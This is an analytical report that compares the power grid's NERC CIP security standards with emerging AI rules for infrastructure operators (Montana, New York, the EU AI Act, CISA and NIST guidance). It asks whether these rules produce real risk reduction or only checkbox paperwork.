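# Would mandatory AI safety controls in critical infrastructure become checkbox compliance? Evidence from the power grid's security rules

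## How the power grid came under mandatory security rules, and what checkbox compliance means

The Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, known as NERC CIP, are mandatory security rules for the companies that run North America's high-voltage power grid. They cover the computers, control rooms and substations that the electricity supply depends on. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-funded body, drafts the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US government agency, makes them binding by approving them. FERC approved the first set in January 2008. Since the rules were phased in, utilities have had to prove to auditors that they comply or face a penalty.

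That record bears on whether requiring operators of power, water or transport systems to test, log and supervise the AI they use would reduce risk or mostly produce files for auditors. People in grid security have had a similar argument about their own rules for years. In *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations*, Sahin, Sahin and colleagues cite earlier critics who saw utilities treating CIP as a "check-the-box" exercise. Yet all 22 professionals they interviewed, who had drafted, applied or audited the standards or advised utilities on them, thought the rules gave the sector a baseline of security.

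### From voluntary rules to law

NERC started as a voluntary organization after a blackout in the US Northeast in 1965, and for four decades nobody could punish a utility for ignoring its rules. That changed after the blackout of August 14, 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. It began by accident, when power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the local utility, FirstEnergy, had let grow too tall. A software fault had stopped the alarms in FirstEnergy's control room, so its operators did not see the trouble spreading. The US-Canadian task force that investigated found several breaches of NERC's voluntary rules, and its first recommendation was to make such rules mandatory, with penalties for violations.

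In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress gave FERC authority over the reliability of the bulk power system, including the power to approve mandatory cybersecurity standards, according to FERC's *Cyber and Grid Security*. FERC certified NERC as the national standard-setter in 2006. NERC already had a voluntary cybersecurity standard from 2003, Urgent Action 1200, and in August 2006 it asked FERC to approve eight longer standards to replace it. FERC approved all eight in *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), better known as Order No. 706. No utility had to show an auditor that it complied before mid-2009.

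In the order, FERC also told NERC to remove references to "reasonable business judgment" from the drafts, along with language that in places let a utility accept a risk instead of dealing with it. Some requirements covered writing a plan or procedure but did not include a duty to carry it out, so FERC told NERC to add one. FERC also held that having a document was not enough to satisfy a requirement, and that auditors should read the document to see whether the company had met the substance of the rule.

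Two regional bodies, SPP and ReliabilityFirst, accepted the principle but worried that without objective documentary tests, audits would vary with the auditor. ReliabilityFirst thought any audit that could lead to a fine should rest only on such tests. FERC conceded that checking for a document is easier but called the approach too cursory to protect the grid. The utility Xcel warned that if regulators could enforce every line of a company's own plan, companies would write less detailed plans.

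Under the first standards, each utility identified its critical assets by its own method. Version 5 replaced that choice with fixed criteria and sorted systems by high, medium or low impact. FERC approved it on November 22, 2013, and utilities had to comply from July 2016. In *Regulating Cybersecurity*, Ellis (2014) reported that critics thought the standards incomplete at best and irreparably flawed at worst. Ellis then asked whether the standards might be a secret success.

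Today's set descends from version 5 and runs from CIP-002 to CIP-015, fourteen standards in all.

| Standards | What they cover |
|---|---|
| CIP-002, CIP-003 | Sorting systems by impact; security policy, and lighter duties for low-impact systems |
| CIP-004 | Background checks, training and access rights for people |
| CIP-005, CIP-006 | Electronic and physical barriers around important systems |
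| CIP-007, CIP-010 | Upkeep: patches, passwords, malware protection, logs, configuration changes, vulnerability assessments |
| CIP-008, CIP-009 | Response to security incidents, and recovery afterwards |
| CIP-011, CIP-012 | Sensitive information, and data links between control centers |
| CIP-013 | Risks that come in through suppliers |
| CIP-014 | Physical attacks on the most important substations |
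| CIP-015 | Monitoring of traffic inside protected networks |

The standards keep changing. A new version of CIP-003 took effect on April 1, 2026, and a new CIP-012 on July 1, according to the April and July editions of ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026). FERC has also approved versions that take effect later. In March 2026, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved revisions of eleven standards to let utilities use virtual machines, which are software copies of physical computers. The same day, FERC approved password and intrusion-detection requirements for low-impact systems. *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026), from Ontario's grid operator, IESO, lists enforcement dates of July 2028 for the eleven revisions, October 2028 for the first version of CIP-015, and July 2029 for the low-impact requirements. FERC had already approved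 a second version of CIP-015 by August 2026, according to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*.

The virtualization order also reopened the old argument about paperwork. Since 2008, a utility whose equipment could not meet certain requirements had needed approval for an exception and a plan for protecting the equipment some other way. NERC proposed letting utilities invoke the exception themselves, document the reason and show it at their next audit. FERC objected that nobody would be able to see how often utilities used the exception. It approved the new wording but ordered NERC to set criteria, make utilities report each use and send FERC aggregated figures every year.

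### Who drafts, approves, audits and penalizes

The companies that must obey the standards play a large part in writing them. A drafting team prepares a text, the industry comments and votes on it, NERC's board adopts it, and FERC approves it or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to address a specific problem, but the new wording still has to go through NERC's process.

*CIP-014-4 Approved*, an account of the latest substation security rule by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, shows how long it can take to revise a rule. On December 3, 2022, somebody shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 42,000 customers lost power during a cold spell. Twelve days later, FERC ordered NERC to study whether its physical security standard was adequate. NERC reported in April 2023 that utilities were assessing their risks inconsistently because the requirement lacked specifics. A drafting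 team formed that November and hoped to finish by the end of 2024. It put four drafts to comment and ballot. The last passed with about 80 percent of the weighted vote in June 2026, NERC's board adopted it nine days later, and FERC approved it on September 10. Utilities have until October 1, 2028 to comply, almost six years after the shooting.

Industry drafting can be a strength or a defect, depending on what one wants from the process. In the 2008 proceeding, the Californian utility PG&E defended it, arguing that it yields measures companies can carry out and sustain. Sahin and colleagues observe that a consensus-based model may produce small changes when a new threat calls for quick ones.

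NERC delegates compliance monitoring and enforcement to six Regional Entities, including ReliabilityFirst. They conduct audits and set penalties, which are subject to review by NERC and FERC. FERC can also enforce a standard on its own. Its staff lead some audits and publish what they learn, as in *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025). Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* covers the next year's report. Software and equipment vendors are not subject to the standards, so a utility that hires one stays responsible for compliance and has to bind the vendor by contract.

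### One rule, written three ways

Much of the dispute over CIP is about what form a rule should take. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. Prescriptive rules specify how the firm must act, outcome-based rules specify what result it must produce, and risk-based rules specify how it must plan. Coglianese and Lazer call these technology-based, performance-based and management-based rules, respectively.

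A prescriptive rule in CIP-007 requires utilities to check every 35 days for new security patches, the updates that software makers release to close security holes. US pipelines had a stricter rule for a year. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ordered pipeline operators to install every patch within 30 days of its release, according to *Cybersecurity Regulation* (Dempsey, 2022). Operators protested that their systems made this impossible.

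TSA's 2022 revision is a risk-based rule on the same subject. An operator must now have a strategy for patching its critical systems, including a method for deciding which patches matter most and a timetable based on that method. The operator must give priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit. If a patch would severely disrupt a control system, the operator may skip the patch but must reduce the risk by other means.

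An outcome-based rule would name a result and a way to measure it. For example, it might require that hired testers fail to break in through any vulnerability for which a patch has existed for two months. Dempsey doubts that regulators can currently write cybersecurity rules of this kind, and compares them with the US rule on child-resistant pill bottles. That rule requires that 85 percent of 200 small children fail to open the bottle within five minutes, and lets the manufacturer decide how to design the cap. Perfect security is impossible, so a similar cybersecurity rule would need an acceptable failure rate to measure against, and nobody seems ready to set one.

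These labels are therefore easy to misapply. TSA's revised directive won praise as "performance-based", though it doesn't measure performance. People in the power industry likewise describe CIP-013, the standard on suppliers, as outcome-based, but it requires a risk management plan, which makes it a risk-based rule in Coglianese and Lazer's scheme.

The right kind of rule depends, in their analysis, on how easily the government can measure the result and how much the firms resemble one another. An outcome-based rule suits problems with measurable results, and a prescriptive rule suits similar firms with stable technology, since a single method will fit most of them. When the results are hard to measure and the firms differ, the theoretical case is strongest for making each firm plan for its own risks. FERC and the industry debated a version of this question in 2008. NERC wanted standards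 to set what a utility must achieve and leave the method open, partly because one compulsory method could give every utility the same weakness. FERC feared that vague standards would lead to inadequate and inconsistent work, and asked for more guidance.

Coglianese and Lazer also work out when a firm will take compulsory planning seriously. A firm learns its net gain from carrying out a plan only by making the plan, so it decides whether to plan based on the gain it expects. If the expected gain exceeds the cost of planning and the actual gain turns out to be positive, the firm plans and acts without a mandate. If the expected gain is less than the cost of planning but the actual gain would be positive, the regulator only needs to enforce the planning. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on this. It requires factories to write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals but does not require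 them to follow the plans. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities had carried out at least some of the projects they identified.

If M is negative, the firm does better by not carrying out its plan, so the regulator must enforce that step too. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common situation is also the hardest, in which the firm gains neither from planning nor from acting on the plan. Such a firm will write the cheapest plan it can unless the regulator can tell a good plan from a poor one. Grid security probably fits this case, because much of the loss from a blackout falls on customers and neighboring utilities, not on the company whose control failed.

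### A test for checkbox compliance

Michael Power, a British scholar of accounting, described the general problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often examine an organization's systems for checking its own work rather than the work itself, and organizations respond by making themselves easy to audit. Power saw two ways this could go wrong. A compliance office may deal with the auditors while everyone else works as before, or the audit may change the work so that staff do whatever leaves a good record.

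Sociologists have found a related pattern, called symbolic compliance, in US employment law. Lauren Edelman showed in 1992 that employers facing vague civil rights statutes set up equal-opportunity offices and wrote policies, which were visible whether or not hiring changed. In later work, she and her colleagues found that judges accepted such structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. An auditor with a list of required documents can make the same mistake. Paperwork can still be useful, as the Massachusetts factories show, so the volume of documents a rule generates is poor evidence of whether the rule works.

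Checkbox compliance means meeting the auditable form of a rule with little effect on the risk behind it. Showing that a company does this requires showing both that it would pass an audit of the rule and that the risk is about as high as it would have been without the rule. Audit results are evidence only of the first. The second requires evidence other than what the company prepared for the auditor. People also tend to lump together three situations that each need a different fix. An engineer who calls the 35-day patch check a waste of time could mean any of them.

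In one form of checkbox compliance, the control is documented but absent. For example, the log shows a patch check every 35 days, but nobody made the checks. The records may be false, or there may be a sound written procedure that the staff never read. An inspector can test the log against traces the work leaves, such as the software versions running on the machines, or can arrive unannounced and question the people who supposedly did the work. Reading more documents will not help much. Coglianese and Lazer give an example from US food safety rules, which require fish processors to plan for contamination and follow their plans. Inspectors came once a year, and in about half of the visits the product line they had chosen was not running, so they reviewed the paperwork and had to trust what the firm told them about the rest.

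In another case, the control is present but useless. Staff make every check on time, but their list leaves out the suppliers of the most exposed equipment, or the likely attackers use stolen passwords and don't need an unpatched hole. A site visit would confirm that the control exists. Dempsey warns that audits of required policies easily stop there, recording whether a policy exists without judging how good it is. Exposing a useless control takes a simulated attack, an expert review of its design, or a comparison of incidents at similar companies with and without it. Regulators may lack the expertise for such a review. Coglianese and Lazer report that US meat inspectors, who were in the plants continuously, could see whether a plant followed its safety plan but could not evaluate the plan. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all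 the plans in their areas.

The remaining situation is a control that works but costs more than the losses it prevents. The patches close real holes, but on machines that an attacker could hardly reach and whose loss would matter little. This is not strictly checkbox compliance, since the risk does fall, but complaints about box-ticking often turn out to be about cost. Judging such a control requires comparing the staff hours and money spent on it with the reduction in expected losses, and considering what the same people would otherwise have done for security. Cost data are fairly easy to collect. Serious attacks on the grid are rare, so the reduction in losses has to be largely estimated, and two honest analysts could disagree about whether the same control is worth its cost.

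## The AI rules that infrastructure operators face now

Most of the AI uses that government security agencies describe in power, gas and water systems advise people, and a few control equipment directly. A rule may need to treat these differently, because a person can catch bad advice before anyone acts on it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sorts the uses of AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment, by how close they are to the machinery. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the document with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries.

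AI exercises direct control closest to the machinery, where some of the small computers that regulate a single process now run lightweight models that detect faults, balance loads or hold equipment in a known safe state. Further away, models scan control-room data for early signs of trouble and alert the operators, predict when a machine will need maintenance, or recommend what to do next. A pipeline company might use such a model to look for leaks, and a water company might use one to schedule its pumps. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, mostly run on the business network, using data exported from the control side. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, also mentions the use of AI for facility inspections, outage modeling and customer service.

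An AI system that only gives advice is effectively in control if the operator accepts every recommendation unchecked. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may miss whatever it misses, and may lose the skill of running equipment by hand. Vendors also build AI into the devices they sell, for example to predict changes in grid frequency, so a utility can acquire AI without meaning to. CISA advises operators to require vendors to disclose the AI in their products and let the operator switch it off.

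### What applies in December 2026

Infrastructure operators face few binding rules written specifically for AI so far. The table lists these rules alongside the grid's existing security rules and the voluntary guidance from CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops technical standards.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main duty | Who checks | Kind of rule | Status |
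|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP | Grid companies | Existing security duties, including control over access | Regional Entities and FERC | Prescriptive on access | In force |
| Montana's 2025 law | Operators of facilities that AI controls | Write a risk management policy | Nobody named | Risk-based | In force |
| New York's 2026 order | 12 named utilities | Report AI uses and how the utility governs them | State Public Service Commission | Disclosure | In force; reports due November 16, 2026 |
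| EU AI Act, infrastructure duties | Developers of safety-related AI and the operators that use it | Manage risks, document, log, oversee | The developer before sale, national authorities later | Mostly risk-based | Adopted; duties start December 2, 2027 |
| CISA's guidance | Nobody | None | Nobody | Voluntary advice | Published December 2025 |
| NIST's infrastructure profile | Nobody | None | Nobody | Voluntary advice | Concept note, April 2026 |

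### Grid security rules already reach AI tools

The CIP standards weren't written for AI, but they govern access to protected systems and information regardless of which software provides it. In a February notice, FERC (2026) described the standards as results-based and not tied to a particular technology or method. That description fits the 35-day patch check poorly, but it helps explain how auditors could address AI without waiting for a new standard.

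They did so in the audits that FERC led between October 2025 and September 2026. FERC staff found AI tools increasingly embedded in the environments that CIP covers, according to Ampyx Cyber. The companies generally had the tools under control but differed in how they handled the tools' access. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* lists ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot as FERC's examples, all general-purpose assistants that people also use for office work. The audits were non-public and covered only several companies, so they don't show how common such tools are across the grid.

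Staff tied the tools to three requirements in CIP-004-7, the standard on people's access. Under R4, a utility must authorize access to its more important systems according to need, check every quarter that each person with access has an authorization on record, and review everyone's privileges at least every 15 months. R5 requires it to revoke access, in some cases within 24 hours of a person leaving. R6 applies similar rules to access to sensitive information about the systems, such as network diagrams.

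If an engineer connects an AI assistant to a folder that holds a control center's network diagrams, anyone who can query the assistant may be able to see the diagrams, including people the utility never authorized. This could happen even if the utility has a complete record of who may open the folder. Part of the difficulty is that CIP-004 covers access by individuals, and an AI tool isn't one. A utility might treat the assistant as an extension of the person using it, or as something that needs its own account, owner and approval. Either reading seems defensible, which may be one reason practice varied.

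FERC staff also suggested points to consider under the standards on electronic barriers, system upkeep, sensitive information and suppliers. The staff created no new standard, and any recommendations that go beyond the existing standards are voluntary. The report's other two lessons concern which generators and control centers the rules cover.

Consultants have started to describe what an auditor might want to see. In *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs*, Schlottmann, who works for the utility services firm NAES, recommends keeping an inventory entry for each AI tool used in compliance work, with its business purpose, owner, access list, change records, test results and version history. Schlottmann stresses that this is good practice and "not a separate AI standard". Most of these records would show that somebody manages the tool, but only the test results bear on the quality of its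 output. The access list is of little use unless somebody compares it with what the tool can reach.

Compliance staff use AI, for example to sort evidence or look for gaps in it. NERC told the US Department of Energy that the bodies enforcing its standards review large volumes of evidence and may consider whether AI can help. If utilities and enforcers both adopt it, evidence will take less work to produce and review. That would ease the burden utilities complain about, but an auditor would still have to look at the equipment to discover that a control exists only in the documents.

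### Montana requires a policy, New York an inventory

Montana's governor signed the state's Right to Compute Act on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker*. The enrolled bill, the Montana Legislature's *An Act Generally Revising Laws Related to Technology* (2025), took effect immediately. The act mainly protects people's right to own and use computers from government restrictions, and only one section covers infrastructure.

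That section, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), applies when a "critical artificial intelligence system" controls a critical infrastructure facility in whole or in part. The organization using the system must develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an international standard or another recognized framework. The section cites the international standard as "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a slip for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI. The operator writes the policy after deploying the system, so the AI may be running the equipment before anyone assesses the risk.

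The section names no agency to review the policy, sets no penalty for failing to write one, and does not require the operator to follow it. In 2008, FERC told NERC to fix that last omission in some of its draft standards. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, this is a risk-based rule without enforcement, so an operator who gains nothing from planning could satisfy it with a short document adapted from a template.

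The original bill was stronger and would have required operators to have fallback mechanisms and review their policies every year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act (SB 212) was introduced to the Montana Senate*. Operators would also have needed to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, but Montana Free Press still lists the bill under a title that provides for shutdowns of AI-controlled infrastructure. The shutdown requirement was the part that an inspector could have tested without reading any documents, by asking the operator to switch the AI off and timing the return to human control.

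The act also leaves unclear which systems it covers. A system is "critical" if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) does not define that phrase. Colorado's 2024 AI law used the same phrase for decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, so an operator might argue that software adjusting a pump makes no such decision. Montana also excludes cybersecurity tools, systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, and chatbots whose terms of use forbid unlawful content.

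Finally, a plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance, and the text does not require that plan to address AI. A power company could cite the plans it already keeps for CIP. As written, the law is easiest to satisfy for companies that already have the most paperwork, though a court might read the provision more narrowly.

New York's Public Service Commission began by ordering 12 electric, gas and water utilities, including Con Edison and National Grid, to report every AI use in their operations, according to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*. The order, issued on September 17, 2026, requires them to describe each system's purpose and how far humans oversee it. In a second filing, each utility must disclose its rules for AI, including how it tests systems before deployment and how staff can override them. Both filings were due by November 16 unless the commission's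 secretary granted an extension.

At this stage, the utilities are describing their own AI use, although *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) calls this an audit. Dennis Dibari, a member of the commission's staff, called the inventory "step zero". Unlike New York City's law on hiring software, the state order does not bring in outside auditors. The commission will review the utilities' practices against their existing duty to provide safe and reliable service.

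The order is a disclosure rule, which Coglianese and Lazer's three types don't cover. It doesn't require any utility to change how it uses AI, though having to describe human oversight to a regulator may prompt some to arrange it. The inventory also gives the commission a list of what a stricter rule would apply to, which it would need before writing one. But the inventory can go out of date as soon as a vendor updates a model. The commission's chair, Rory Christian, said that utilities will report twice a year, but the order requires only the two filings.

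In March 2026, an Arizona utility commissioner opened an inquiry into how electric, gas and water companies use AI, and scheduled a workshop for October. The inquiry is a request for information and imposes no controls.

### The EU's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets far more detailed duties for AI in infrastructure. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to be safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

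The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Its preamble seems narrower, covering only systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. It gives water pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centers as examples, and excludes components used only for cybersecurity. Software that balances load across a grid could cause damage if it failed, so it appears to meet the definition, but it fits the preamble badly because the grid may need it to run. A developer can also conclude that a listed system is not high-risk because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment, but must document the reasoning. Montana's exclusions are nearly the same.

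Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it. The provider must manage the system's risks throughout its life, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, and build in automatic logs and a way for humans to oversee the system. It must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A utility that buys the system has lighter duties: it must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the utility has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. A utility that builds its own system has both sets of duties.

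This is mainly a risk-based rule, since each provider identifies its own risks and decides how to handle them. (EU officials also call the Act "risk-based", but they mean it sorts AI systems into tiers by how dangerous they are.) The rule has some prescriptive elements, such as the six months for logs and the two-day deadline for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline for most other serious incidents is 15 days. The accuracy requirement looks outcome-based but sets no level to measure against, the same problem Dempsey saw in cybersecurity.

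The provider of an infrastructure AI system judges its own compliance before the system goes on the market, with no outside assessor. It checks its quality management system against the Act, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that it designed the system as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, the label that EU law requires on many products. National authorities can demand the documents and investigate later, and fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act sets no schedule of inspections comparable to the audits that North American grid companies face.

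A provider that does this carelessly could produce a complete file for a system that works poorly, and nobody outside the company might read the file until something went wrong. But the provider usually knows the system better than any inspector, and a signed declaration gives an authority specific claims to disprove. Outsiders will have less information because these systems are listed in national registers instead of the EU's public database.

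None of this applies yet. The duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. EU negotiators agreed on May 7 to postpone them, Parliament endorsed the change on June 16, and the Council adopted it on June 29, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline. Duties for infrastructure AI now start on December 2, 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI inside products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts, the date is August 2, 2028. Some other parts of the Act started on December 2, 2026, but *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, lists only new prohibitions and a duty on providers of AI that generates text, images, sound or video.

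PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place. Self-assessment depends heavily on such standards, because without them each provider would decide for itself how accurate a water pressure monitor has to be. Two of NERC's regional bodies had a similar worry about audits in 2008.

The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties start in December 2027, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption doesn't cover systems intended for public authorities. Infrastructure equipment can stay in service for decades, so systems installed before that date could remain outside the rules for a long time. The exemption also gives providers a reason to avoid large upgrades.

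### Voluntary guidance and the White House accord

CISA's guidance explains how AI should work alongside control equipment in more detail than any of these laws. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. If AI only makes recommendations, the company can review them through its existing process for approving changes. If AI changes the control logic itself, CISA recommends using safety thresholds or independent sensor readings to trigger human intervention, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. CISA also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

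CISA also advises operators to test AI away from live equipment first, and to set performance thresholds below which the process falls back to conventional automation or manual control. It recommends that logs identify the AI separately from human users and other machines. An inspector could test several of these measures directly, for instance by feeding bad sensor data to a test system and seeing whether the fallback engages. CISA's recommendations also include governance structures and clear roles, which are much easier to show in a document than in operation.

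According to the document, current international standards for AI mostly suit office systems. It can be difficult to trace why a model made a decision, which complicates regulatory audits. CISA considers it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for operational technology.

A fictional example in the guidance shows how hard it is to set measurable safety requirements. A company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It will count the project a success if downtime falls by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent. False alarms, which can distract operators and lead to further mistakes, only have to be "rare", but a regulator writing an outcome-based rule would need to set a numerical limit on them.

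Following CISA's guidance is voluntary, and so is using NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general method for identifying and managing the risks of an AI system. NIST is working on a version for infrastructure. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note dated April 7, 2026, proposed that this version cover predictable behavior, safe failure and rigorous testing, and give operators measurable steps. Its examples of systems that may come into use, which include agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own and robots with fail-safe controllers, are more autonomous than most of those in CISA's list. NIST had no draft when it announced the project, and its *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* invited operators and suppliers to join a group that would give feedback.

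Voluntary guidance can gain legal weight when a law refers to it. Montana law directs operators to consider the latest version of NIST's framework or a comparable one, so a finished profile could influence what counts as a reasonable policy. The profile could also supply a test that the statute lacks, if NIST's steps turn out to be as measurable as Sheh and Stanley intend.

AI companies have made separate, voluntary commitments to the US government. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). That is why FERC's staff use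 the term for office assistants like Copilot. The accord places no duty on utilities. An audit of an AI company's internal controls might help a utility choose a supplier, but it would not cover the systems the utility connects the model to.

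## Deciding which systems the rules cover

Montana and the EU both leave companies some room to decide that an AI system falls outside the rules. The first CIP standards left utilities much more room, and a utility that wanted to avoid work could do so most easily when deciding which of its systems were covered. If it concluded that it owned nothing critical, most of the standards did not apply to it, and an auditor could still find all its files in order.

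### When utilities chose for themselves

Under the first version of CIP-002, each utility used its own risk assessment method to identify its "critical assets", the facilities, systems and equipment whose loss would affect the reliability or operability of the bulk electric system. The utility then listed the computers associated with those assets, its "critical cyber assets", and the other standards protected only the computers on that list. FERC saw the weakness of relying on each utility's own judgment and told NERC in 2008 to add an outside review of the lists, as FERC chairman Jon Wellinghoff explained in *2009 FERC Cybersecurity Letter* (2009). More than a year later, NERC was still drafting the change.

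Meanwhile, NERC had asked companies which critical assets they had identified in the second half of 2008. Michael Assante, its chief security officer, reported the answers in *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*, a letter to the industry dated April 7, 2009, about three months before audits were due to begin. Only 31 percent of the companies that responded reported a critical asset, and 23 percent reported a critical cyber asset. Assante did not find these totals very surprising, because most of the smaller companies on NERC's register own nothing that needs the strongest protection. He was more worried that only 29 percent of generation owners and operators reported a critical asset, and fewer than 63 percent of transmission owners, the companies that own high-voltage lines and substations.

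In *Assante Throws Down the Gauntlet on CIP-002* (2009), Dale Peterson, a specialist in control-system security, doubted that anyone could justify such low numbers. Control Global's *The electric utility industry needs to address all of their critical assets* (2009) called the letter a "scathing indictment" of the industry. Wellinghoff was also concerned but pointed out that the survey counted small companies the same as large ones with many more generating units. The 29 percent could therefore own most of the country's generating capacity or only a little of it.

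The survey also recorded only what companies had declared. Measuring how much they left out would have required comparing their lists with the grid itself. Assante announced a review of this kind for two groups of companies, 73 percent of which had declared no critical assets.

Some of the under-reporting may have been an honest mistake. Engineers design the grid to keep running after the sudden loss of any one large component, so few components look critical on their own. Assante explained that this reasoning fails for cyberattacks because an intruder may be able to operate equipment as well as disable it, and can reach several substations at once over a network. He suspected that some utilities had started by assuming that nothing was critical and then added assets to the list. He suggested that they instead treat every asset as critical until they could show that it wasn't.

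The early standards also gave companies reasons to alter their equipment. They excluded devices that communicate without a routable protocol, which uses addresses that let messages travel between networks, so a utility could take a substation's computers out of scope by removing their network connection. Electric Energy Online blamed such exclusions, along with the undefined risk method, for letting utilities minimize what they counted. CIP-002 also requires companies to consider black-start units, which can start without outside power and help restart the grid after a blackout, so a utility had a reason to stop offering a power plant as one.

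Either step would shorten the list, but they have opposite effects on risk. Removing a connection closes a route for remote attackers, though the utility may lose its live view of the substation. Withdrawing a black-start unit leaves the grid with one less way to recover from a blackout. Assante's survey could not show how often companies did either, because a company that had emptied its list this way looked the same as one that never owned anything critical.

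The incentive to leave assets out remained after the first standards. In Power Magazine's *The "Dark Side" of Reliability Regulation*, the energy lawyer Caileen Gamache warned that CIP-014, the flexible rule on substation attacks, might encourage companies to name as few assets as possible.

### Fixed thresholds and their edges

NERC put specific criteria for critical assets into version 4 of CIP-002, which its board approved in January 2011. The ISO/RTO Council (2011), which represents grid operators, supported a uniform method but called version 4 an "interim step". FERC approved version 4 in *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards*. Under version 5's impact ratings, a company could no longer exempt a grid facility by calling it unimportant. NERC's *CIP-002-8* (2024), the latest revision, keeps this structure. The table shows the main criteria that involve power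 plants. Megawatts (MW) are counted within a single interconnection, one of the separate synchronized grids that make up the North American system.

| Impact rating | Examples of what falls under it |
|---|---|
| High | Control centers that balance supply and demand for 3,000 MW or more; control centers that run a plant of 1,500 MW or more along with others |
| Medium | Computer systems shared by generating units that total 1,500 MW or more at one plant; control centers that run 1,500 MW or more across several smaller plants |
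| Low | Systems at other covered facilities |

An auditor can check most of this against plant ratings, without debating how a company judges risk. But any cutoff treats nearly identical plants differently, and companies can design around it. The criterion for a single plant counts only shared computer systems that could affect 1,500 MW of generation within 15 minutes. A 2,000 MW plant with four 500 MW units, each with its own control system, may therefore have no medium-impact system. Separating the control systems keeps a single failure or intrusion from stopping the whole plant, but it helps less against an attacker who breaks into one system and uses the same method on three identical ones.

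FERC's auditors keep finding companies that interpret the rules' coverage too narrowly. In 2024, staff advised companies to treat control centers at the same site as one, even if they were logically separated on the computer network. A year later, staff found companies that had left small generators on local distribution networks out of their totals. Many of these generators are below 10 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a measure of size close to megawatts, but staff found companies that operated over 500 of them, with a combined capability of more than 1,700 MVA in one interconnection. These generators all count toward the total because the control center criterion does not require a generator to be part of the bulk electric system.

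### Four small operators and one control room

Suppose four companies each operate a 500 MW power plant in the same interconnection. Each company rates its systems low impact because its plant is far below 1,500 MW. But all four have hired the same contractor, whose staff monitor and control the plants from one room. Anyone who took over the room's computers could shut down 2,000 MW at once.

Criterion 2.11 of the current standard applies to any control center that performs the functions of a generator operator if the generation totals at least 1,500 MW in one interconnection. The wording does not limit the total to plants with the same owner, so the contractor's room rates medium impact. The total counts each plant's highest rated capability over the preceding 12 months, not its output, so a plant that seldom runs counts in full. If two of the plants were in Texas, which has its own interconnection,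 and two were in the East, the total in each interconnection would be no more than 1,000 MW and the room would not meet the criterion.

NERC's definition of a control center makes the mistake easier. For generation, it means a facility that performs the tasks of "a Generator Operator" for plants at two or more locations. Each of the four companies operates at only one location, so it might conclude that it has no control center to rate. The contractor controls plants at four locations, but CIP-002 binds only companies on NERC's register, and the contractor may not be on it.

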